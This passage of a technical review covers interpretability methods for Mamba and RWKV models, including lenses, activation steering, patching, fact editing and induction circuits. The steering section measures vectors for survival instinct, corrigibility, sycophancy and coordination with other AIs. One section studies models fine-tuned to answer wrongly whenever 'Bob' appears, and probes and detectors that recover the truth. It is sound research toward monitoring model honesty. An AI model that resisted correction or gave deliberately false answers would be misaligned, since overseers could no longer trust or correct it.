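tuned lens(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The model stays frozen while training adjusts the translator to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q_ℓ:

loss_ℓ = average over tokens of Σ_v p(v) log [ p(v) / q_ℓ(v) ]

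If the model finally gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the lens gives each 50%, the loss is 0.37 nats. The loss is zero when the two distributions agree. Because the lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, right or wrong, a good tuned lens shows which prediction the computation is heading toward but gives no independent evidence of whether that prediction is true.

Paulo and colleagues found that in Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, the tuned lens has lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity falls steadily with depth. (Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens.) At the same relative depth, Mamba's tuned lens has higher perplexity than those of RWKV-4 and Pythia at all the sizes they tried. With the logit lens, Mamba's perplexity is much higher in the early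 layers and about the same as RWKV-4's in the later ones.

They attribute the difference to the models' token matrices rather than to recurrence. The Mamba models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits, whereas the other models have separate matrices. Early in Mamba, the residual stream is still close to the input token's vector, so the lens returns that token, which is rarely the correct next token. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because they had no Mamba with separate matrices to compare.

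A later experiment on Mamba-2 shows that a logit lens can miss information already present in early layers. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) used prompts about capitals, languages, chemical elements, writers and colours. At layer 3, a classifier could distinguish these categories with 94% accuracy, but the logit lens returned meaningless fragments such as "dust" and "undle" because the directions encoding the category didn't yet line up with the output vocabulary. By layer 33, the lens returned "located", "author" and "symbol".

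### Steering by contrastive activation addition

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to make some behaviour more or less likely. Contrastive activation addition computes it from pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same two-option question, for example whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. The vector for layer ℓ is the difference in means at the position of that letter:

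v_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ | behaviour) − mean(h_ℓ | opposite)

Paulo and colleagues multiplied v_ℓ by factors between about −3 and 3, added the result, and measured how much the probability of each behaviour changed. They tested coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

Steering had the largest effects in the middle layers of all the models. It changed Mamba's probabilities by at most 0.15, for survival instinct, and BTLM's by at most 0.2, for hallucination. Steering hardly changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-5 responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but its response was more consistent across layers.

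These effects are modest, even though the paper reports the most responsive layer for each multiplier. The vectors also aren't normalized, so a multiplier of 1 doesn't add a vector of the same size in each model. Llama 2 had its own chat training, while RWKV-5 was fine-tuned on a different chat dataset, so the gap between them can't be attributed to architecture.

The same method can steer the recurrent state. Replacing h_ℓ with the state s_ℓ in the formula gives a vector (or matrix) to add to the layer's state. The AAAI version of *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025) notes that a Mamba block has two such states, one for the short convolution and one for the state update. Steering the state alone changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-5. Steering both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less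 than the sum of the two effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the residual stream already changes the state, because later writes to the state depend on the residual stream.

The measured effects don't support their expectation that the compressed state would make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers. But editing the cached state has a practical advantage, because the edit carries forward by itself during generation, whereas an edit to the residual stream has to be repeated at every token. For RWKV-5, they took the state difference between "(Use French.)" and "(Write in English.)", multiplied it by 0.5 and added it once, just before the response to "Tell me a story about dogs". The model wrote a story in French about a dog called Harry. When they used the difference between the styles of a text message and a novel, a multiplier of 1 produced a cheerful message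 about new AirPods, and a multiplier of 2 produced only "U ok?". They present these as examples and give no success rate.

A steering effect is also weak evidence of how the model normally produces the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural change in activation between two tasks, in a Qwen and a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. They achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers, while vectors scaled down to the natural length had very little effect. An effective vector can therefore push the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

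### Finding the right answer in a "quirky" model

In their third experiment, Paulo and colleagues tested whether the residual stream still distinguishes true from false when a model has been trained to answer wrongly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba 2.8B and of BTLM for each of eleven true-or-false tasks, including capitals, sentiment and arithmetic. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob".

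They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, only on easy questions in Alice's prompts. They then tested the probes on hard questions in Bob's prompts, counting only cases where Alice and Bob give different answers. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe that matches the truth scores 1, one that matches Bob's answers scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

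| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |

(The paper's summary table gives 0.52 for BTLM in the last row, but its own scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

On average, the probes distinguish true from false fairly well in both architectures, and slightly better in Mamba, but scores vary widely between tasks. In Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment and 0.90 on which hemisphere a place is in, but 0.49 on modular addition and 0.52 on squaring, which is no better than guessing. BTLM did about as badly on those two tasks. Contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels, fell to 0.54 in both models when its training data mixed all the contexts.

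They also built a detector for Bob's prompts. It fits a normal distribution to the probe outputs from all layers on easy Alice prompts, then flags any prompt whose outputs lie far from that distribution. Here the transformer did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba.

### Can a lens decode the recurrent state?

All these tools except state steering act on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers, so they don't depend on how information reached a position. If "Mary" is present in the residual stream at the last token, a lens will detect it whether an attention head copied it from an earlier position or a recurrent layer read it out of its state. The tools' success is therefore promising for monitoring recurrent models but provides almost no evidence about circuits. Paulo and colleagues list the absence of circuit-level methods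 as a limitation and suggest trying to extract predictions from the state itself.

That is harder because the state isn't in residual-stream coordinates. In the original Mamba, the state has 16 numbers per channel, and their effect on the output at a later token depends on that token's C_t.

Simple probes have given discouraging results. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, averaged the 16 state values in each channel of Mamba-130M and trained a classifier on the result. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it put all 1,043 sentences in the same class. The averaged states of ten unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. Probes on the layer's output avoided this collapse. Wagh and Singh attribute the problem to the geometry of the state, but the averaging probably contributes, since it discards the differences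 between coordinates that C_t uses to select content. The averaged state still retains some information, since it allowed 79.0% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 84.4% for averaged layer outputs.

A stronger decoder recovers much more of the text from the state. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, loaded the final states of a frozen Mamba into a second Mamba and trained it to reconstruct the original text. For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction (ROUGE F1) was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Numbers were the part of speech lost most often. This shows that the state retains a lot of the text, but the decoder is also a language model and can fill gaps with plausible words. The experiment also doesn't show what a given layer holds.

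A lens for the state now exists. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted one to three generations of Mamba, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how a small change in each number of the state s_ℓ changes the final residual stream at the current and later tokens, and averaged these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts. The resulting matrix J_ℓ translates a state into the coordinates of the final layer, where the usual last steps turn it into words:

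state lens(s_ℓ) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ s_ℓ)

Nobody trains this lens to find particular concepts. Wang and Reid tested it on prompts with a known intermediate idea that the text never mentions, such as the city in a question about the state where the Space Needle stands. The score depends on the best rank that the concept reaches at any layer. Always ranking first gives 1, a best rank of 10 gives about 0.5, and never entering the top 100 gives 0. For Mamba-2, the state lens did better than three lenses on the residual stream, including one that uses the same derivative method:

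| Task | State lens | Residual, same method | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.379 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.647 |
| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.292 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.049 |

Shuffling the state's coordinates before applying the lens cut the score on multi-step questions to 0.021, so the result depends on which values are stored in which coordinates. In the other Mamba models, the best state lens scored higher than the derivative-based residual lens on four or five of the six task families.

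The Space Needle prompt shows why it helps to examine both the state and the residual stream. At layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back at the last token. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the state lens's top 100, though the model answered correctly. The lens's averaged derivative may miss content that only certain later tokens read out.

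A lens may read out content that the model doesn't use. When Wang and Reid pushed Mamba-2's state from one word's lens direction towards another's, the new word entered the five most likely next tokens in 258 of 335 trials, and reversing the push never had this effect. This shows that the directions can influence the output. But the model still got all 37 previously correct answers right after the researchers deleted up to ten of the lens's directions from the state at each of 33 middle layers. It may have relied on other parts of the state, or on copies in the residual stream. The lens also can't identify which token wrote a concept into the state, so studying how tokens exchange information still requires the interventions described in the previous section.

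### Steering Mamba through "activation bottlenecks"

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* uses this kind of analysis to try to improve performance. The method first breaks each layer's parameters into sparsely used parts and looks for a layer where the measured entropy peaks, which is layer 20 in the 24-layer Mamba-130M. Within that layer, it selects activation dimensions that vary strongly across texts (the paper calls them delta-sensitive, after the selection gate) and measures how far next-token accuracy falls when each is set to zero. In later runs, it multiplies 435 dimensions by 5 and another 155 by 2, so the "subspace" includes 590 of the layer's 768 dimensions. The edited vector has the width of the residual stream, and the edit doesn't specifically target the recurrent state.

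The paper reports an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, which cover question answering (TriviaQA, SQuAD, MuSiQue, DROP), instruction following (IFEval) and long contexts (RULER). The multipliers came from general text and needed no tuning for each task. On that text, next-token accuracy rose only from 47.0% to 48.5% with a factor of 5, and fell to 41.6% with a factor of 20.

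Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For Mamba, it reports an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, on IFEval. In another table, the steered and unsteered models both score 72.5% on IFEval. The method amplifies most of the selected dimensions because zeroing them one at a time lowered accuracy, yet zeroing all the selected dimensions together raised it from 63.5% to 78.0%. The intervention may well help on some tasks, but these results don't establish that a bottleneck at layer 20 is the reason.

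The paper's evidence on induction is weaker still. It finds that recurrent states at matching positions in repeated sequences are very similar, and takes this as a sign that Mamba detects the repetition. High similarity would count as evidence only if states at non-matching positions were clearly less similar, and Wagh and Singh found near-identical directions for unrelated sentences in a model of the same size. The paper also reports that the state's norm grows as the context repeats, but a state that accumulates information could grow on other text too. Neither observation involves changing the state to see whether the model stops completing the pattern.

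## Factual recall: where Mamba looks up facts and how they reach the last token

The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" doesn't contain its answer, so a model has to get "German" from its weights, unlike in induction and IOI, where the answer is already in the text. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the standard three-stage account of factual recall in transformers, which dates from 2022 and 2023. Early attention layers gather information about the subject ("Angela Merkel") at its last token. MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about her at that position. Then attention at the last token of the prompt extracts the fact that matches the relation ("mother tongue").

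Kevin Meng and colleagues located the enrichment stage in GPT models by patching, and showed that editing a single MLP matrix could change a fact. Mor Geva and colleagues traced the extraction stage with attention knockout. Mamba has no MLPs or attention heads, but it could still carry out the same stages with other components.

### Patching facts in Mamba-2.8b

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for these stages in Mamba-2.8b (64 layers) and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size (32 layers). Their patching experiments covered 400 facts from six relations, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport. A typical clean prompt is "Michael Jordan professionally played"; the corrupted prompt replaces Jordan with Pelé, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They patched the residual stream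 at one layer and position at a time and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" came back.

Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching had large effects in two places. What they call the early site is the subject's last token ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and the late site is the prompt's last token in the late layers. The late site is unsurprising, since a patch there restores nearly the whole computation. The early site matches what Meng and colleagues found in GPT models. The shift from one site to the other is abrupt. Up to layer 46, patching is effective at the subject's last token and has almost no effect at the end of the prompt, but after layer 46 a patch at the end restores the answer completely. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that this division is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

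The early site shows that information about the subject is present at that position, but not that the model looks up the fact there. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so restoring Jordan's identity would bring back "basketball" even if a later layer did the lookup at another position. Narrowing down where the lookup happens requires finding which parts of the layers process the subject.

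### No clear counterpart to the MLP

Sen Sharma and colleagues next patched three vectors inside the Mamba layer, ten neighbouring layers at a time. These were the output of the convolution and state update (s), the output gate (g), and the layer's final output:

o = W_o (s ⊙ g)

where W_o is the last linear map. Patching s had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models. Patching o had strong effects at both sites. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the early site and not at the late one, but no part of the Mamba layer behaves that way. The gate comes closest, with a larger effect at the early site, but the effect is very weak.

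They also restored the clean residual stream at one layer while holding s, g or o fixed at its corrupted values in all layers at that position. If the patch then stops working, the information has to pass through the part they held fixed. At the subject's last token, holding any of the three fixed substantially weakened patches made before about layer 27. Holding o fixed weakened them most, followed by g and then s. At the end of the prompt, holding s or o fixed weakened patches in layers 47 to 50.

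From these results, they conclude that W_o plays a central role at the early site. To isolate its contribution, they subtract the separate effects of patching s and g from the effect of patching o, and a sizeable effect remains at that site. But W_o is the same matrix in both runs, and restoring s and g together restores o exactly, so the remainder comes from s and g acting together, not from anything W_o adds. For example, if s and g both go from 1 to 2, their product goes from 1 to 4, an increase of 3. Changing either alone increases it by only 1, which leaves a remainder of 1. The experiment supports a role for the gated product as a whole, but it can't show whether W_o stores the fact.

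### Editing facts with ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues developed for GPT models, treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. Suppose the aim is to make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". ROME takes the matrix's input at the subject's last token as the key k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v\* that produces "England" while disturbing unrelated answers as little as possible. Finally, it changes the matrix W so that k\* returns v\*. The simplest update that does this is

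ΔW = (v\* − W k\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ k\*)

This is the same kind of correction as in the delta rule, but ROME makes it once, in the weights, whereas DeltaNet makes one in the recurrent state at every token. (The full method also takes into account how keys usually vary, to limit the change for other inputs.)

In a transformer, ROME edits the output matrix of an MLP. Mamba has three candidate matrices for this edit, and Sen Sharma and colleagues tried each across the layers, using 2,000 examples from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. Efficacy is the share of edits that make the new answer more probable than the old one, generalisation is the same share measured on paraphrases, and specificity is the share of related subjects that keep their own answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three measures, which a single low result reduces more than it would the arithmetic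 mean. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.4 have a harmonic mean of 0.67 and an arithmetic mean of 0.8.

| Matrix | What it feeds | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | Convolution and state | Good scores in a range of early to middle layers, but edits in the early layers generalise poorly |
| W_g | Output gate | Good scores in early to middle layers, unpredictable after layer 30 |
| W_o | Residual stream | Best overall; score and generalisation fall after about layer 43 |

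The paper reports the same test on Pythia's MLP output matrices, but it gives the scores for both models only as curves across layers, with no overall score to show which model is easier to edit. Edits work over a broad range of layers in Mamba, as earlier studies had found in transformers.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the original fact was in the edited matrix. In Mamba, edits succeed in three different matrices, in many layers each. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best layer to edit in a transformer is largely unrelated to the one that patching identifies. The layer that patching identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, it was layer 12, 16 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location.

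### Reading the answer from the subject's vector

If the middle layers really enrich the subject's last token, the answer should be fairly easy to extract from that position. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the rest of the model's computation with a linear function of the subject's vector, plus a constant:

F(s) ≈ β J s + b

Here s is the residual stream at the subject's last token, J is the derivative of the final output with respect to s, averaged over five examples of a relation, and β is a scaling factor. This approximation gave the model's answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

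This is some of the best evidence that Mamba has an enrichment stage, because it concerns what the subject's vector contains as well as where patches work. But it covers only a minority of relations, and the researchers searched for the layer, scale and rank of J that worked best. For the other relations, either the subject's vector doesn't contain the answer yet or extracting it takes a more complicated function.

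### Blocking what a token passes on

To trace how information moves between tokens, Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried to block one token from influencing another by subtracting the first token's contribution to the state readout at the second. Mamba could often still use information from the blocked token, both when copying text and when recalling facts, because information also passed through the convolution.

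Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked the flow of information from chosen tokens to all later tokens by replacing what the chosen tokens passed on in selected layers with an average value. They used facts from the same six relations. They found that information about the subject moves in two steps. If the subject has several tokens, the very early layers gather the information at the last one, and layers 43 to 48 then carry it to later tokens. Information from the other words moves in the early-middle layers, where blocking it lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%.

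They caution that this kind of block also changes the states of the tokens in between. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", blocking "Jordan" affects "professionally" as well as "played". The answer may become less likely because "played" no longer receives information directly from "Jordan", or because "professionally" now passes on different information. So the experiment shows when the information leaves the subject, but not which route it takes.

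Layers 43 to 48 lie between 67% and 75% of the way through the model. Two other interventions put the transfer at about the same depth, though all three were on one model. Patching the subject's last token stops working around layer 46, and edits to W_o work less well after about layer 43, presumably because information about the subject has by then begun to move to later tokens.

### Cutting only the links to the last token

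Endy and colleagues ran knockout experiments on more models and isolated the direct route from chosen tokens to the last one by setting the implicit attention weights between them to zero. In the original Mamba (Mamba-1), each channel has its own matrix of these weights. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one matrix, so the operation is closer to ordinary attention knockout. Mamba-2's usual code never computes that matrix, so they had to rewrite the layer to construct it.

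The main comparison used 672 CounterFact facts that Mamba-1, Mamba-2, GPT-2 and Falcon-Mamba (a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mamba-1) all recalled correctly. Testing each model on all the facts it knew gave similar patterns.

| Link to the last token from | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers |
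| Relation words | Drop, then sharp rise, in later layers | Drop, then sharp rise, in later layers | Large drop in early layers, weaker later |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Large drop |
| Last token itself | Drop, then sharp rise, near the end | Little effect | Little effect |

(The entries describe changes in the probability of the right answer.)

The subject result, which is the important match, also held for several Llama 3 and Mistral models. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were around 70% of the way through the network, which agrees with the depth Sen Sharma and colleagues found using a different method.

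The first-token difference probably has little to do with factual recall. Transformers often put weight on the first token regardless of its content because their softmax weights must sum to one. Mamba's implicit weights don't have to.

The result for relation words is harder to interpret. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", "is" and "owned" fall within three tokens of the end, so the convolution can carry them directly to the last position. The knockout by Endy and colleagues leaves the convolution intact, so Mamba may still use the relation early through this path, as GPT-2 does. In the blocking experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues, words outside the subject mattered in early-middle layers. That is consistent with early use of the relation, but also with relation words first passing information to one another and only later to the last token.

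When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Cutting the link in the last layer alone accounts for the rise. They don't explain this odd result. Removing a link can evidently do more than take information away, so the other late rises in the table may not be good evidence about normal recall either.

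To find out which channels carry the subject to the last token, they also sorted channels by learned decay rate and compared the slowest third with the fastest third. The share of a token's write that survives until a later position is exp(A ΣΔ), where ΣΔ is the sum of the gates of the tokens in between. If ΣΔ is 5, a channel coordinate with A = −0.1 keeps 61%, while one with A = −2 keeps less than 0.01%. Cutting the subject's links in only the slow channels did about as much damage as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast channels did very little.

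This result partly follows from the sorting, because a fast channel carries little information over a long distance, so cutting its links has little effect. The slow channels had no comparable role for links from the first token, the relation words or the last token, which is more informative. But the sorting uses only the learned rates, and a slow channel can still forget quickly on a text that produces large gates. Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational.

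### Shared stages or only a shared depth?

Besides recalling facts at roughly the same depth, Mamba and transformers both collect information about the subject at the subject's last token. That information stays important there through the middle layers, then moves to the end of the prompt. Both architectures make this last transfer with the part of the layer that mixes tokens, which is attention in transformers and the convolution and state in Mamba. It's reasonable to say that they follow the same procedure for these steps.

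The evidence for the lookup itself is much weaker. No experiment covered here shows a particular part of Mamba adding facts to the subject's vector, as MLPs are thought to do in transformers. The linear approximation suggests that some facts are available in that vector, but they could have got there in a quite different way.

Transformers also differ in which components they use to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, patched the subject's last token in several model families. GPT-2 XL and a Llama model relied mainly on early MLPs, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it relied more on early attention. Severing those attention layers in the Qwen models had little effect, which seemed to contradict the patching results. However, a third experiment, which zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time,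 again suggested that these models relied more on attention. Since transformers with the same basic design can differ in this way, Mamba's lack of an MLP counterpart doesn't by itself imply that it uses a different algorithm.

Recent work also complicates the standard account. Hochman and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for minimal sets of layers that had to process the subject before the model could give the right answer. These sets usually skipped layers, and most facts had at least one alternative set that also worked. In their illustration, the representation of "Angela Merkel" first needs to pass through layers 4 and 8, while the layers between them can process another person's name without changing the answer. The Mamba experiments that patch or cut nine or ten neighbouring layers together can't identify which individual layers are needed, so two models could produce similar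 curves even if they look up facts in quite different layers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the subject's last token matters in both architectures because both read from left to right. A model can first identify the subject at its last token, and later words can use whatever the model has found by then. The researchers expect other left-to-right architectures to show the same pattern.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words using context on both sides. Patching still revealed an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs. The site's effect was weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right transformers, even for facts recalled with similar confidence. Left-to-right reading may therefore strengthen the pattern, but it isn't necessary for it. One of the two main models,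 Dream, started from the weights of a left-to-right Qwen model and could have inherited the site, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch and also has it.

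## Induction in a small pretrained Mamba model

In induction, a recurrent model has to keep an answer from the text in its state until the cue appears again, which it doesn't have to do in factual recall. Besides comparing learned features, *Towards Universality*, by Wang and colleagues, traces how Mamba-130m does this. The model is pretrained on ordinary text and has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

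Because the tokens in the A B … A sequences are random, the model can't rely on having learned in training that B tends to follow A. The two A's are 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart, and each result is an average over 128 sequences. Each of the 24 short convolutions reaches back three tokens, so together they reach back only 72. When the A's are 128 tokens apart, the convolutions can't carry B forward on their own, so at least one layer's state must hold it.

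### Working back from the state to the tokens

Wang and colleagues used the path patching described earlier. They started from each layer's state just before the second A, then worked back to the state input and the convolution input of the layer that mattered most. The table gives the average change in the logit of B. The corrupted prompt has a different B, except in the last column, where it has a different first A. "B+1" is the token right after B.

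| Distance between the A's | State, layer 12 | State, layer 17 | State, layer 20 | Layer 17, state input at B+1 | Layer 17, convolution input from B | Layer 17, convolution input from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 | −9.69 | −9.11 | −8.27 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 | −11.25 | −15.17 | −9.44 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 | −16.84 | −13.95 | −11.35 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 | −10.64 | −13.71 | −9.07 |
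| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 | −9.13 | −9.50 | −8.96 |

Layer 17 clearly matters most. A fall of 9 in B's logit cuts its odds against any token with an unchanged logit by a factor of about 8,000. The effect hardly depends on distance, and at 128 tokens it is still 87% of its size at 8 tokens. If the effect is roughly proportional to the amount of stored information that survives, the state keeps about 99.9% of that information per token. At 99% per token, only 30% would survive the extra 120 tokens. So the parts of the state that carry B must decay very slowly, at least on these sequences.

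The other layers are harder to judge because the paper gives averages without error bars. Some layers that Wang and colleagues treat as irrelevant show changes of up to 1.3 in the wrong direction, which is probably noise. The effect at layer 20 is small but probably real, since it is negative at every distance and shrinks steadily. Layer 12 has no consistent effect up to 32 tokens, but at 64 and 128 it lowers the logit by about 2, more than layer 20 does. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. Since the experiment holds the state of layer 17 at its clean value, layer 12 must act through what later layers compute around the second A. It could add some evidence for B directly, or change how layer 17 reads its own state. The circuit may therefore have an additional part at long distances.

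Within layer 17, replacing the state input at B+1 lowers the logit by 9 to 17. Replacing it at A or B changes the logit by at most 0.01, and at the two positions after B+1 by at most about 0.5. The results for B+1 should roughly match those for replacing the whole state, since the whole state includes the input at B+1 and the other inputs barely matter. They match at 8, 64 and 128 tokens, but at 32, replacing the input at B+1 has almost twice the effect of replacing the whole state (16.84 against 8.73). The paper doesn't explain this gap. Differences between the random samples may account for some of it, but the exact sizes are probably best treated as rough.

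Patching the convolution's input shows that the write at B+1 depends on both B, one position back, and A, two positions back. Putting A′ in A's place lowers the logit of B by 8 to 11. B is still in the text in the resulting sequence, A′ B … A, so a model that simply favoured tokens it had seen before would still favour B. A probably doesn't just control how strongly the layer writes B either, because A and A′ are both random tokens, and swapping them would then strengthen the write about as often as it weakened it. The layer must store B in a form that depends on which token came before it.

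### One sequence through both circuits

Take the sequence "moon brick seven … moon", where the right continuation is "brick".

In the two-head transformer circuit, the previous-token head adds information about the preceding "moon" to the key at "brick". At the second "moon", the induction head matches that key and copies "brick" to the output. The circuit does nothing relevant at "seven".

In a sequence that contains "moon brick seven" and later repeats "moon", layer 17 of Mamba-130m stores the pair "moon brick" when it reaches "seven". There, its short convolution combines "moon" and "brick" into the vector x_t, and the layer adds B_t x_t to its state. It writes nothing useful about the pair earlier, at "moon" or "brick". The pair stays in the state until the second "moon", when the layer reads the state and "brick" becomes the likely next token.

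| Role | Two-head transformer | Mamba-130m, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Linking "brick" to "moon" | Previous-token head, at "brick" | Short convolution, at "seven" |
| Storing the pair | A key and a value at "brick" | One write to the recurrent state |
| Retrieving "brick" | Induction head, at the second "moon" | State readout, at the second "moon" |

Wang and colleagues describe the stored pair as in a key-value format. They don't show which vectors act as the key and the value, but the layer's equations suggest how it could work. Some channels of x_t could carry "brick", while the write vector B_t = Δ_t · W_B x_t (not the token B) reflects "moon". Their product would then store "brick" under "moon". At the second "moon", C_t = W_C x_t would need to point in a similar direction to the earlier B_t for the readout C_t h_t to return "brick".

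For this to work, the layer has to recognise "moon" two tokens back when it writes to its state, and as the current token when it reads from it. It can do both because each channel has its own convolution filter. W_B can draw on channels that pass on the token from two positions back, and W_C on channels that pass on the current one.

The layer presumably writes every neighbouring pair in the sequence the same way, so more than a hundred pairs may overlap in one state by the time the second "moon" appears.

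### Off-by-one writing

Nothing in the architecture forces Mamba to wait until "seven". At "brick", the convolution already has access to both "brick" and "moon", so layer 17 could write the pair there. Wang and colleagues call the delay the off-by-one motif: information about a token enters the state at the next token's position. (In one passage of the paper's first version they gave the position as B, but they corrected this to B+1 in the published text.)

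The delay also appears outside induction. In the same model, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on IOI sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to". Changing the state input affected the choice between the names only at the token right after a name, such as "and" after "Brandon". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso independently found the same delay in the larger Mamba-370m, for names and for other entities. Arora, Rathi and colleagues also found it in most of the small Mamba models they trained on synthetic recall in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025).

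A researcher who expected Mamba to work like a transformer and patched the state input only at B would measure a change of 0.01 and might conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have an explanation for why Mamba writes late. One idea is that waiting lets the model detect whether a name or phrase continues before storing it. But for names of several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the mark in the state after the first token, not the last. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because it comes from comparing vectors and not from an intervention.

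Another possible reason is that the original Mamba computes Δ_t, B_t, C_t and the written content from the same x_t. At "brick", x_t may have to reflect "brick" so that the layer can look up anything stored under that word. Using the current token mainly for reading and earlier tokens mainly for writing might reduce interference between the two. This explanation is speculative, and it is probably wrong if Mamba-2, which computes these quantities separately, writes just as late.

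### How far "the same algorithm" goes

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. If that algorithm is "link B to A when B appears, then use the second A to look B up", the evidence for the first step is good. The patches show that a single write requires both tokens and that B's later advantage depends on this write.

The evidence for the second half is less direct. The second A stays the same in all the reported experiments, and none of them replaces C_t or the readout at that position. Changing the first A has a large effect, which implies that the model compares the second A with what it stored, but the results don't show that C_t in layer 17 makes the comparison. A direct test would use prompts with two pairs, swap the pairs' first tokens in the corrupted version, and patch only C_t at the last position.

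Wang and colleagues report only the logit of B, so it isn't clear whether the replacement token gains what B loses, as it should if the patch swaps one stored answer for another. All the patches put corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether a part is necessary, but not whether layer 17 and the parts that feed it are enough for induction when the rest of the model runs on corrupted values. Wang and colleagues call their comparison between the architectures qualitative.

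This comparison is between a partial account of one small Mamba model and a simplified account of transformers. All the patching results are for Mamba, and the two-head circuit comes from earlier work on small attention-only models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in transformers with more layers and MLPs.

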